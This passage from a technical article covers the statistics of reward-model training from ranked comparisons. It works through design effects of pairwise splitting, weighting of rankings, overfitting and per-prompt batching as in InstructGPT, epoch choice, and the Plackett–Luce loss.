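Over all pairs, the squared differences add up to K times the sum of the squared x's, minus the square of their sum. That is K × 1 − 0 = K. Therefore

H = K/4.

**Gradient.** Each pair contributes −(x of winner − x of loser)/2. A response that wins W of its pairs loses the other K − 1 − W, so its x enters the total with coefficient −(2W − (K − 1))/2. The constant part of that coefficient is the same for every response and cancels, because the x's sum to zero. What remains is

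gradient = −(x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_KW_K).

**Variance of the gradient.** In a ranking of K responses, let W be the number of comparisons a response wins. If the response is equally likely to take any rank, W is equally likely to be 1 of the K values 0, 1, …, K − 1, so its variance is (K² − 1)/12. The K responses always have K(K − 1)/2 wins in total, so when one response wins more, the others together must win less. The covariance between the wins of any two responses is therefore the variance divided by −(K − 1), or −(K + 1)/12.

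The gradient's variance has one part from the squares of the x's, which sum to 1, and another from the products of different x's, which sum to −1. It follows that

J = (K² − 1)/12 + (K + 1)/12 = K(K + 1)/12.

Dividing J by H gives

design effect = (K + 1)/3.

The result does not depend on x, so it holds for length, tone or any other feature that differs between the responses. Han and Xu's general variance formula also gives this factor when all the rewards are equal.

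The previous section's correlation of 1/3 gives the same answer more quickly. A ranking compares each response with K − 1 others, and each of these K − 1 pairs has correlation 1/3 with the other K − 2. The variance of their sum is therefore 1 + (K − 2)/3 = (K + 1)/3 times what it would be under independence.

The effective number of comparisons is the number of pairs divided by the design effect:

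m = [K(K − 1)/2] / [(K + 1)/3] = 3K(K − 1) / (2(K + 1)).

| Responses ranked (K) | Pairs | Design effect | Naive standard error too small by a factor of | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 3.33 | 1.83 | 10.8 |

If the naive formula gives an error bar of ±0.010 for a dataset of nine-way rankings, the correct one is about ±0.018.

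Going from four responses to nine multiplies the pairs by six but the information by only three, because the number of pairs grows with the square of K, whereas m grows by roughly 1.5 for each additional response. Theoretical work on sample sizes supports this. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) shows that collecting rankings of k items instead of single comparisons reduces the required sample by a factor of k, not by the number of pairs. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) likewise finds that estimation accuracy depends on the number of rankings times the number of items in each.

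Hajek and colleagues also analyse keeping only pairs that have no response in common, which makes the naive formula correct because these pairs are independent under Plackett–Luce. A ranking of four responses yields only two such pairs, and a ranking of nine yields four, with one response left over. The full set of 36 correlated pairs from a ranking of nine holds 2.7 times as much information as those four. It is usually better to keep all the pairs and correct the error bars, and a loss for the whole ranking extracts slightly more information still.

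Simulations support the robust formula. Han and Xu generated about 5,800 rankings of three to six items each, from a pool of 200 items with similar rewards, and fitted them with the pairwise split. Over 300 repetitions, the robust 95% intervals contained the true reward 95.0% of the time. The design effect for that mix of ranking lengths is about 2, so naive intervals would have been about 30% narrower and contained the true reward only about 83% of the time.

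The correction also takes little computation when each item has its own reward. Only pairs that share an item are dependent, so the formula needs probabilities for at most three items at a time. The corresponding calculation for the full likelihood goes through every possible order. For this reason, Han and Xu split races into pairs when they rated 2,814 Hong Kong racehorses from 6,328 races with up to 14 runners. A race of 14 evenly matched horses gives 91 pairs, worth about 18 independent comparisons.

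### When the responses differ in quality

The factor (K + 1)/3 is exact only for equal rewards. Suppose eight of nine responses have the same reward and the ninth is different, and the developer wants to know how far the ninth is from the rest. The design effect is then one plus seven times the correlation between any two of its pairs, and Plackett–Luce gives that correlation:

| Reward of the ninth response relative to the others | Correlation between two of its pairs | Design effect |
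|---|---|---|
| 2 below | 0.47 | 4.3 |
| equal | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 2 above | 0.11 | 1.7 |

The asymmetry arises because the Gumbel distribution produces very high draws more often than very low ones. A poor response wins mainly when it gets a very high draw, which lifts it above several others at once. A strong response loses mainly when a rival gets a high draw, and because rivals' draws are independent, its losses are nearly unrelated. The design effect approaches 1 for a response far above the others and K/2, or 4.5, for one far below them.

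So the naive error bars are least misleading for the top responses, which matter most to a developer who samples several responses and keeps the best. This depends on the noise being Gumbel. If the noise were symmetric, a response above the average would have the same design effect as one equally far below it. The developer can compute the robust variance without knowing the shape of the noise, because J comes from the observed gradients. For planning a dataset before collecting labels, (K + 1)/3 is a reasonable starting point.

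### How to weight rankings of different lengths

If every prompt has the same number of responses, a weight based on that number multiplies every prompt's loss by the same constant, which leaves the fitted rewards unchanged. Weights matter when the number of responses varies, as in InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses.

Give prompt i the weight wᵢ, and let Hᵢ and Jᵢ be the curvature and gradient variance of its summed pair loss. The variance of the fitted θ is then

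(w₁²J₁ + w₂²J₂ + …) / (w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …)².

This is smallest when a small increase in any one weight changes the top and the bottom by the same proportion. For prompt i, that means wᵢJᵢ/Hᵢ must have the same value as for every other prompt, so the best weight is proportional to Hᵢ/Jᵢ. Choosing weights to minimize the robust variance is a standard principle, as *Fast construction of efficient composite likelihood equations* (2017) notes. For rankings of equally good responses it gives

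best weight ∝ H/J = 3/(K + 1).

Each pair has a weight of 0.6 in a ranking of four and 0.3 in a ranking of nine, so a pair from the shorter ranking should count twice as much as a pair from the longer one.

Two common methods give ratios on either side of this one. Adding up the losses from all pairs gives every pair the same weight, a ratio of 1 to 1, which under-corrects for the dependence. Averaging within each prompt divides the shorter ranking's loss by 6 and the longer one's by 36, so the weights of their pairs have a ratio of 6 to 1, which over-corrects.

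Of the two mistakes, per-prompt averaging loses more information. In a dataset with as many four-way as nine-way rankings, and equally varied responses in both, one ranking of each kind is together worth 3.6 + 10.8 = 14.4 independent comparisons with the best weights. Plain summing reduces this to 13.6, a loss of 6%, and per-prompt averaging reduces it to 10.8, a loss of 25%. By coincidence, 10.8 is also what the developer would get by using only the nine-way rankings.

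Besides affecting precision, the weights decide which prompts the network fits best when it cannot represent what people want on every prompt. Under plain summing, a prompt with nine responses adds six times as many pairs to the loss as a prompt with four. If the longer rankings mostly concern one kind of task, the rewards will reflect preferences on that task more than on others. A developer who wants each prompt to count equally may reasonably accept the loss of precision from averaging.

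### More responses or more prompts

The calculation so far, in which longer rankings always help, assumes that θ is the same for every prompt, and it often isn't. People may want long answers to a request for an essay and short ones to a factual question. A ranking of a hundred essays would then be strong evidence about how much people prefer long essays, but no evidence about how long they want answers to factual questions to be.

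Split the variance from a single comparison into two parts. The between-prompt part comes from differences in θ from one prompt to another. The within-prompt part is the remaining noise in the labels. Extra comparisons on a prompt average out only the within-prompt part, whereas extra prompts average out both. For n unrelated prompts with m effective comparisons each,

variance = (between-prompt part + within-prompt part / m) / n.

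Suppose the two responses in a comparison typically differ by one unit of length. If they are equally good on average, H for one comparison is 1/4, so a single comparison has variance 4. Now suppose people choose the longer response 75% of the time on half of the prompts and 25% of the time on the other half. The between-prompt part of the variance is then 1 and the within-prompt part is 3.

With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of θ is 0.063 for single pairs, about 0.043 for rankings of four responses and about 0.036 for rankings of nine. These figures are approximate because they reuse the values of m for equal rewards. The standard error cannot fall below 0.032, however many responses the developer adds to those 1,000 prompts. A developer who has nine responses per prompt could reach 0.032 by collecting another 278 prompts with nine responses each.

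The contrast is sharper when the budget is fixed. Suppose raters have time to read 36,000 responses and the developer chooses how to divide them among prompts.

| Responses per prompt (K) | Prompts (n) | Effective comparisons per prompt (m) | Standard error if θ is the same on all prompts | Standard error if θ varies as above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,000 | 1 | 0.0149 | 0.0149 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 2.25 | 0.0122 | 0.0139 |
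| 4 | 9,000 | 3.6 | 0.0111 | 0.0143 |
| 9 | 4,000 | 10.8 | 0.0096 | 0.0179 |

Rankings of nine are the best choice if θ is constant but the worst with the variation in this example, where rankings of three are slightly better than rankings of four. The standard error for single pairs is the same in both columns. Each prompt has only one comparison, so no two labels share a prompt, and differences between prompts are just another source of noise in each label.

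Counting only the responses that raters read leaves out other costs. Sorting nine responses takes more effort than reading them, which favours short rankings, while finding a new prompt and reading it also takes time, which favours longer ones. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one more effective comparison on an existing prompt, the variance for a given budget is smallest when

m = √(c × within-prompt part / between-prompt part).

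In the example, with c = 4, the best m is √12, or about 3.5, which corresponds to a ranking of four. A developer could estimate the ratio inside the square root from a pilot study with several independent comparisons on each prompt, but not from single pairs on separate prompts.

Variation between prompts also makes the naive standard error much too small. In the last row of the table, 4,000 rankings of nine give 144,000 pairs and a naive standard error of 0.0053, but the correct figure with varying θ is 0.0179, more than three times as large. The design effect is 11.5, of which the shared impressions within each ranking explain only 3.3. A robust variance that treats each prompt as a cluster accounts for both sources, because J measures how much whole prompts differ in their gradients, whatever the reason. It assumes that the prompts are independent, which may fail when a few raters label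 most of them.

The best weights also change when θ varies. A long ranking then adds less new information relative to a short one, since each comes from a single prompt. With the numbers above, the best weight for a comparison from a ranking of four is about 4.2 times that for one from a ranking of nine, up from 2 times. As the between-prompt part grows, this ratio approaches 6, the ratio under per-prompt averaging.

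Joe and Lee (2009), in *On weighting of bivariate margins in pairwise likelihood*, found a similar pattern in more general clustered data, where each pair is two measurements from the same cluster. As Varin and colleagues report, dividing a cluster's pair loss by one less than its size works well when the measurements are nearly independent. When they are strongly dependent, dividing by a quantity proportional to the number of pairs works best. No fixed rule is best for every dataset, so a developer with rankings of very different lengths would do better to estimate H and J for each length and weight by their ratio. Averaging within prompts is a sensible default only where preferences differ greatly from one prompt to the next.

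## Overfitting from repeated responses, and per-prompt batching

The variance formulas for rankings apply to a fit that has reached the minimum of its loss. Developers rarely train a reward model that far, because a large network can memorize its training pairs before it gets there. They usually stop after one or two epochs (passes over the training data). At that point the rewards depend on both the comparisons and how the developer grouped them into updates.

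### The InstructGPT result

The InstructGPT team had rankings of four to nine responses for each of 33,207 training prompts. Splitting the rankings gives between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties, which the team dropped. A reward model with 6 billion parameters overfitted when the team trained it on the shuffled pairs. The team then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same update. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the model no longer overfitted and that its accuracy and log loss (the Bradley–Terry loss) on validation data were much better.

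The team published no figures for this comparison, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. The paper's main text gives only computational efficiency as a reason for batching, and mentions the overfitting in an appendix.

The appendix also doesn't give the number of pairs per update in the shuffled run. The final run used 64 prompts per update, or about 519 updates in an epoch. If the shuffled run used 64 pairs per update, it made 6 to 36 times as many updates. The team trained with Adam, which rescales gradients so that the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate. More updates would therefore have moved the parameters further, and part of the benefit of batching may have come from making fewer updates. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to the final recipe, but a sixfold increase in updates is a much larger change.

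### Correlated labels or repeated text

The appendix offers two explanations for the overfitting: correlated labels and repeated updates on the same text. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combines the two. He attributes the overfitting to correlation and says batching helps because each prompt contributes one grouped update instead of appearing in many.

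Both InstructGPT runs used the same rankings, so batching did not change how correlated the labels were. Correlation alone therefore can't explain why one run overfitted and the other did not. But a short calculation suggests that correlation makes repeated updates more harmful.

If no text repeats and a comparison is independent of all earlier ones, the network's parameters contain no trace of that comparison's noise when the update happens. The expected gradient is then the gradient of the expected loss, so a small enough step improves predictions for new comparisons on average. This fits the claim in *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019), a study of language modelling, that overfitting does not occur when training lasts one epoch. Shuffled pairs that share a response don't meet this condition, because the network may already have adjusted to the result of A against B by the time A against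 C comes up.

Suppose A, B and C are equally good and the first update uses a pair in which A beat B. The update raises A's reward, so the network predicts a small gap d between A and C. The expected slope of the loss on A against C is σ(d) − P, where P is the probability that A beats C.

- If a new rater judges A against C, P is 1/2. The slope is positive, so on average the second update lowers A's reward and undoes part of what the network memorized.
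- If both pairs come from one ranking, P is 2/3. The slope stays negative until d reaches 0.69, so on average the second update raises A's reward further.

The effect grows as the network trains on more pairs from the ranking. If A has won its first seven pairs in a ranking of nine, it wins the eighth and last with probability 8/9. The network can lower its training loss on A's remaining pairs by memorizing one rater's passing impression of A, but this doesn't help it score new responses.

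Rankings also encourage memorization because their pairs never contradict one another. A network that can recognize all nine responses can keep lowering the loss on all 36 pairs by spreading the nine rewards further apart, without limit. If 36 raters each judged a different pair and the responses were equally good, the labels would almost always contain cycles, and no set of rewards can match every label in a cycle. The best-fitting rewards are finite unless the responses split into two groups with every member of one beating every member of the other. With 36 random labels, the best-fitting rewards are finite 93% of the time.

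The InstructGPT paper treats overfitting in a second epoch as evidence that repeated updates cause overfitting. However, a second epoch repeats the labels as well as the text. If A beat B in the first epoch, A is certain to beat B in the second, so the two labels share all their noise. Overfitting in a second epoch therefore can't show what repeated text does by itself.

### An experiment to separate them

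A developer could separate the two explanations by training four reward models on the same prompts and responses:

| | Pairs shuffled | Pairs batched by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One rater ranks all the responses | repeated updates, shared noise (InstructGPT's first run) | one update, shared noise (InstructGPT's final run) |
| A different rater judges each pair | repeated updates, fresh labels | one update, fresh labels |

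If repeated text is enough to cause the overfitting, the shuffled run with fresh labels should overfit about as badly as InstructGPT's first run. If overfitting also requires the labels to share noise, that run should do about as well as the batched runs. The calculation above suggests the second outcome, at least for responses of similar quality. All four runs should make the same number of updates, with a learning rate tuned for each, so that differences in the amount of training don't affect the comparison.

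Simulated labels would let a developer do this without paying human raters. In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), a 6-billion-parameter reward model stands in for human raters, and smaller reward models train on labels sampled from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. A developer could use the same setup to produce rankings by adding one Gumbel draw to each response's reward and sorting the responses by the total. To imitate fresh raters, the developer would make new draws for every pair. The label for any given pair would have the same probabilities under both methods, so the two sets of labels would differ only in whether pairs within a set share noise.

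A fifth run could test whether shared noise causes overfitting when no text repeats. Each prompt would have only two responses, and a few simulated raters, each with their own taste for length, would judge hundreds of prompts each. If the validation loss rose within one epoch, repeated text would not be necessary for overfitting. The model might instead learn the average taste of those few raters, which would be another error, one that batching by prompt could not correct.

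Zhu and colleagues labelled their pairs independently given the large model's rewards, and the test loss of their smaller models still began to rise after one to two epochs. Repeating the same text with the same label therefore causes overfitting even when different labels share no rater noise. The experiment did not test repeated text with new labels.

### How memorization makes probabilities overconfident

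A network memorizes a response when it ties part of the reward to details that identify that particular text, rather than to features that also matter in other texts. This lets it widen the gap between the two rewards in a training pair without learning anything general. If the network gives the winner a probability of 0.75, the pair adds 0.29 to the loss. Tripling the gap raises the probability to 0.96 and cuts the pair's loss to 0.04.

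The same parameters also produce the rewards of new responses, so gaps between new responses tend to widen too. Suppose people prefer the better of two new responses 75% of the time, and the network always gives that response the higher reward. Wider gaps leave its accuracy unchanged but not its log loss:

| Predicted gap | Probability for the favoured response | Accuracy | Validation log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
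| 1.1 (correct) | 0.75 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 75% | 0.65 |
| 3.3 | 0.96 | 75% | 0.86 |

A network that predicted 0.5 for every pair would have a log loss of 0.69. This network's log loss is higher because its reward gaps are three times too large, even though it picks the right response every time. In practice, memorization also adds noise to the rewards of new responses, which reverses the order of some close pairs. This lowers accuracy, but usually less noticeably than log loss rises.

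Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured memorization directly in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English conversations in Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, excluding each rater's comparisons from the training data of five models. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that models trained on the pair give to the human label, minus the average from models not trained on it. Most pairs had a positive score.

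Their training curves are consistent with memorization. Training loss fell sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the models began to see the same pairs again. Validation loss and accuracy were best after one epoch. After three epochs, validation accuracy had dropped from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that the strength of people's preference for the winner predicted a model's performance very well on pairs in its training data, but much less well on pairs it had not trained on. They call this a misallocation because the models did not mainly memorize the hard cases, whereas an ideal model would handle clear preferences with general rules and memorize only the subtle ones. The Bradley–Terry loss probably explains the pattern, since widening the score gap on an easy pair lowers the loss and rarely conflicts with other labels.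 For PRISM, the researchers also added a loss term that depends on preference strength, which may have contributed, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, which has no preference-strength ratings to put in the loss.

Whether inflated gaps do harm depends on how the developer uses the rewards. Picking the best of several responses depends only on how the rewards rank them, so multiplying every reward by the same positive factor doesn't change which response is picked. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the language model moves further from the original than the developer intended.

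### The batching algorithm

For a prompt with K ranked responses, per-prompt batching has four steps:

1. Run the network once on each response to get the rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_K.
2. Take the difference in reward for each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs and compute its Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Average these losses within the prompt.
4. Average over all the prompts in the batch, compute the gradient and update the parameters once.

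The pairs affect a response's reward only through a single total. For response j, the push on its reward is

(pairs won by j − sum of its predicted win probabilities) / number of pairs.

At the start of training, when the nine rewards are about equal, each response is predicted to win 8 × 0.5 = 4 of its comparisons. The top response won 8, so its push is (8 − 4)/36, or about 0.11. The response in fifth place won 4, so its push is zero. With shuffled pairs, the fifth response would get four pushes up and four pushes down in separate updates, and its reward would swing back and forth during the epoch.

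Batching also saves a lot of computation. For K = 9, batching needs 9 forward passes (runs of the network on one text), whereas scoring both responses in each of the 36 pairs takes 72. For K = 4, the numbers are 4 and 12. In general, batching reduces the number of passes by a factor of K−1. InstructGPT could have at most 2,304 pairs in one update, from a batch of 64 prompts with nine responses each, or 576 responses.

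Developers can also avoid repeated updates by discarding pairs. One option is to draw a single random pair from each prompt. Another is to keep only pairs with no response in common, which the previous section discussed as a way to get independent comparisons. For rankings of nine equally good responses, the methods compare as follows over one epoch:

| Method | Forward passes per prompt | Updates that include a given response | Effective comparisons per prompt |
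|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 pairs, shuffled | 72 | 8 | 10.8 |
| All 36 pairs, batched by prompt | 9 | 1 | 10.8 |
| Four pairs with no shared response, shuffled | 8 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| One random pair | 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

Batching keeps all the information in the ranking for about the same computation as the four separate pairs. Using a single random pair takes much less computation but wastes most of the labeler's work, so it makes sense when labels cost almost nothing and there are plenty of prompts, as may happen with an AI judge. Drawing a different pair from each prompt in every epoch recovers more information but also brings back the repeated updates.

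### What batching leaves unchanged

If every prompt has the same number of responses, averaging the loss over all pairs at once gives the same value as averaging within prompts and then across them. The batched and shuffled losses are therefore the same function of the parameters, with the same minimum, curvature H and gradient variance J. When the number of responses varies, averaging within prompts also changes each prompt's weight, but a developer can choose those weights separately from the batches.

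Batching therefore changes how training proceeds but not where it would eventually end up. A network trained for long enough on batched rankings could still memorize every response and widen the gaps without limit, so batching needs early stopping to work. This agrees with the InstructGPT results, in which training for several epochs quickly made the validation loss worse even with batching.

Per-prompt batching also adds no information, so error bars that treat the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses as independent are equally wrong with or without it.

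Batching by prompt also doesn't address noise that different prompts share. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had divided the rankings equally, each would have ranked responses to about 830 prompts, and any one contractor's tastes would have influenced most of the 519 updates. The argument that fresh data does not cause overfitting then fails for noise that comes from raters, because the parameters already reflect each contractor's tastes when that contractor's next ranking comes up.

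Text can also repeat across prompts, as it does between turns of the same conversation in the helpful-harmless data. Batching by exact prompt would treat these turns as unrelated. To avoid repeated updates on such data, a developer would need to put each conversation in a single batch.

### Costs and variants

The main drawback of batching is that it uses more memory. To compute a gradient, the computer has to store intermediate results for every response in the update, which means 576 responses for 64 nine-way rankings but only 128 for 64 separate pairs. Developers can reduce this by processing one prompt at a time and adding up the gradients before they update the parameters. If even nine long responses don't fit in memory together, developers can score all nine without storing intermediate results, use the push formula to compute each response's push, and then run the network again on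 one response at a time. This takes 18 forward passes instead of 9, but processing the 36 pairs separately would take 72.

Per-prompt batching also makes the gradient noisier for a given number of pairs. Pairs from the same ranking share noise, so the 2,304 pairs in a full batch are equivalent to only about 690 independent comparisons. In a shuffled batch of the same size, nearly all the pairs would come from different prompts, so the gradient would have about 3.3 times less variance. But computing it would take 4,608 forward passes, compared with 576 for the per-prompt batch. With 576 passes, a shuffled batch could hold only 288 pairs, so per-prompt batching gives a less noisy gradient for the same computation.

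Meta's Llama 3 team reduced computation further by putting a prompt and all its responses into one sequence. Raters compared two responses and sometimes edited the better one, so each prompt had two or three ranked responses. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and each of three responses has 200, scoring them separately requires processing 3,600 tokens, compared with 1,600 in a single sequence. This approximates separate scoring, since the network may use earlier responses when it scores later ones. The team shuffled the responses, which stops the network from simply learning that the best one comes first. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that combining the responses made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

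Texts packed into one sequence may be unrelated. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes packing several pairs into each training sample and blocking attention between them, so that one pair cannot affect another's scores. Packing saves computation whichever pairs share a sample, but it prevents repeated updates only if the pairs from one prompt are in the same update.

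*PairCFR* (2024) tested grouping in a text classification experiment where no text repeated within an epoch. The training data paired texts with edited versions that have a different correct label. Each batch either kept a text together with its edited versions or was drawn from a full shuffle. With an ordinary classification loss, the results were mixed, and for one network, T5, grouping did worse than shuffling on three of the test sets. Grouping helped more reliably with a second loss that explicitly compares the texts in a batch. These are not reward models, but the result suggests that putting related texts together has no dependable benefit of its own. That fits the view that per-prompt batching helps mainly by removing repeated updates.

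### Does one epoch remain the best choice?

Researchers were training reward models for one epoch before InstructGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers tried to train a reward model and a language model as a single network. They had at most 60,000 samples for the reward and 2 million episodes for the language model, so performing well on both tasks would have required many epochs on the reward data and led to overfitting. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models for one epoch in 2020. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) also describes training for one epoch, with 512 pairs per update, because longer training could overfit, but it gives no figures for the longer runs.

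Later results differ on how much a second epoch matters. *Command A* reports that its reward models memorized so much that performance collapsed in a second epoch, so the team trained for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. Verhoeven and colleagues saw accuracy fall by only 2 to 3 points over three epochs.

Other teams found no harm from training for more than one epoch. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how reward models favour long answers, accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly even after five epochs. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), the validation loss of models trained on 400,000 comparisons levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in the third. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained reward models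 from many combinations of starting model and dataset, varying the learning rate and the number of epochs. Eight of the 18 best models they list were trained for two epochs. Models trained for more than one epoch also worked well in reinforcement learning.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from what each team measured. *A Long Way to Go* reports accuracy, and *RewardBench 2* mostly scores whether a model picks the correct response out of four. Neither measure penalizes a model that ranks responses correctly but scores them too far apart. The *RewardBench 2* list also includes only the best model for each combination, so it shows that two epochs can work well but not that they usually help. If the number of epochs made no difference, one would expect a fairly even split like the one Malik and colleagues found.

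The number of trainable parameters is likely to matter too. The two-epoch runs in *Regularizing Hidden States* used LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters. When the researchers trained all the parameters, they stopped after one epoch because those models were more prone to overfitting. But LoRA doesn't prevent overfitting. Verhoeven and colleagues also used it, training only about 2% of the parameters of a 1-billion-parameter model, and still found that one epoch was best.

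Zhu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for stopping early. Suppose A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. The dataset compares A with B a thousand times but A with C only once. C wins that single comparison with probability 0.27, and if it does, the fit that minimizes the loss puts C infinitely far above A. A single gradient step from equal rewards would still leave A well ahead, because it moves each reward in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses, and A would have about 460 more wins than losses while C would have only one more.

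This argument uses the number of wins as a measure of evidence, but a ranking inflates that number. The top response out of nine has eight wins, all from one rater's impression of it, while the winner of a separate pair has one. Averaging over the prompt's 36 comparisons gives those eight wins a total weight of 8/36, so training pushes up the top response's reward less than the separate winner's.

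Another way to limit memorization is to replace the hard labels of 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues' method, iterative data smoothing, moves each label toward the model's own prediction after every epoch:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability.

In their experiments with neural networks, β was 0.7. If the model gives the winner a probability of 0.8 after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The loss on that pair is now lowest at a gap of 1.8, so the next epoch no longer pushes the gap toward infinity. With reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the test loss rose after one to two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off. They also found it helpful to return to the best version of the model at the end of each epoch, which may account for part of the stability. *Command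 A* also used soft labels, but its label of 0.999 for the most reliable pairs caps the gap at 6.9, which still allows a lot of memorization.

Smoothing can't distinguish memorized noise from a real preference, though. If the pairs from a ranking are shuffled and the model has already memorized a rater's impression of A, its predictions for A's pairs will reflect that impression, and so will the new labels.

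A rising validation loss is not always a good reason to stop training a language model. The InstructGPT team fine-tuned language models on human demonstrations for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to rise after the first epoch, but human ratings kept improving. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models trained on long worked solutions. With more epochs, the models became more confident in predictions that differed from the validation data, but they also solved more problems. The gains levelled off as the models approached full memorization. For a reward model used only to pick the best response, accuracy may also be a better guide than log loss. If the size of the rewards matters, as in reinforcement learning, both are worth watching.

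New comparisons improve a reward model more dependably than repeated ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. A second epoch takes about as much extra computation as doubling the data but adds no new judgements.

Comparing studies by epochs alone is also misleading, because an epoch repeats responses more often in some datasets than in others. When developers shuffle the pairs, one epoch includes each response once if every response belongs to a single pair, 2.7 times on average in UltraFeedback, and eight times in rankings of nine responses. In Community Alignment, the winner of each four-way choice appears three times and each loser once. Two epochs on separate pairs therefore include each response fewer times (two) than one epoch on shuffled rankings of four (three).

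## Losses that treat a ranking as one observation

Per-prompt batching changes when the network sees the pairs from a ranking, but the loss still scores each pair as a separate observation. The alternative is to give the whole ranking one probability, using the Plackett–Luce formula, and to train on the negative logarithm of that probability. With the rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_K listed in the rater's order, the loss for one ranking is

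loss = Σ [log(exp(rⱼ) + exp(rⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)) − rⱼ],

where the sum runs over the rater's K−1 choices.

Like the pairwise loss, this loss is a sum of terms, but each term is conditional on the earlier choices, as the chain rule of probability requires. The developer can therefore add the terms without assuming the choices are independent.

The formula needs all K rewards at once, so a developer who uses it also gets per-prompt batching.

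### A ranking of three

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the rater ranks them in that order. Under Plackett–Luce, A comes first with probability 0.506 and B then beats C with probability 0.622, so the ranking has probability 0.315. Splitting the ranking into pairs instead multiplies the probabilities of A over B (0.622), A over C (0.731) and B over C (0.622), which gives 0.283.

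The split gives this order a lower probability than Plackett–Luce because the product also gives a total probability of 0.208 to the two cycles, which no ranking can produce. If we leave out the cycles and rescale the six possible orders to add up to 1, the split gives this order a probability of 0.358, which is higher than under Plackett–Luce. It is higher because the split counts A's win over C as new evidence, even though that win already follows from the other two results.

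The two losses also push the rewards differently. The push on a reward is the negative of the loss's slope with respect to that reward, so a positive push raises it.

| Response | Current reward | Push under Plackett–Luce | Push under the pairwise split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ranked first) | 1 | 0.494 | 0.646 |
| B (ranked second) | 0.5 | 0.070 | 0 |
| C (ranked third) | 0 | −0.564 | −0.646 |

When the ranking is split into pairs, B's push is zero because its one win equals its predicted number of wins. Under Plackett–Luce, a response's push is 1 if the rater ever picks it and 0 otherwise, minus the sum of its chances of being picked at each choice where it was available. B had a 0.307 chance at the first choice and a 0.622 chance at the second, so its push is 1 − 0.307 − 0.622, or about 0.07.

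The difference in shape is clearer in a long ranking. With nine responses whose rewards are equal, the split's pushes fall in even steps from 4 for first place to −4 for last. Under Plackett–Luce, they start at 0.89 for first place, fall to 0.25 for fifth and end at −1.83 for last. The developer can offset the difference in overall scale by changing the learning rate, but last place would still move a reward about twice as far as first place does. This asymmetry comes from the model's Gumbel noise, in which very low draws are rare, so a response seldom comes last through bad luck alone. But if raters order the bottom of the list carelessly, Plackett–Luce puts the most weight on their least reliable judgements.

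Like the pairwise loss, the Plackett–Luce loss keeps falling as the network spreads the rewards apart, so the developer still needs to stop early.

### How much information the split discards

The ordinary formula gives correct error bars for Plackett–Luce if the model holds and the rankings are independent of one another. At the true rewards, the expected gradient of each choice is zero whatever the earlier choices were, so the gradients of different choices are uncorrelated. The variance of the total gradient therefore equals the curvature of the loss, and Plackett–Luce doesn't need the robust variance that splitting a ranking into pairs requires.

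It also gives smaller errors. To see by how much, take K equally good responses and a feature x, scaled as before so that its values sum to zero and their squares sum to 1. When m responses remain, the information in the rater's next choice is the variance of x among those m. Every set of m responses is equally likely to remain, so the expected variance is

(1 − 1/m) / (K − 1).

Adding this up over the choices, from m = K down to m = 2, gives

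information per ranking = (K − H_K) / (K − 1), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

For the split, the information is H²/J, the inverse of the robust variance for one ranking. With the earlier values H = K/4 and J = K(K+1)/12, it equals 3K / (4(K+1)).

An average pair contributes a curvature of 1/(2(K−1)). Dividing the Plackett–Luce curvature of a ranking by this gives the effective number of comparisons, 2(K − H_K).

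| Responses ranked (K) | Information, split | Information, Plackett–Luce | Share the split keeps | Effective comparisons, split | Effective comparisons, Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 94% | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 0.675 | 0.771 | 88% | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| very large | 0.75 | 1 | 75% | about 1.5K | about 2K |

With nine responses, a developer who uses the split needs 14% more rankings to reach the same precision, or must accept standard errors 7% larger. With four responses, the figures are 6% and 3%.

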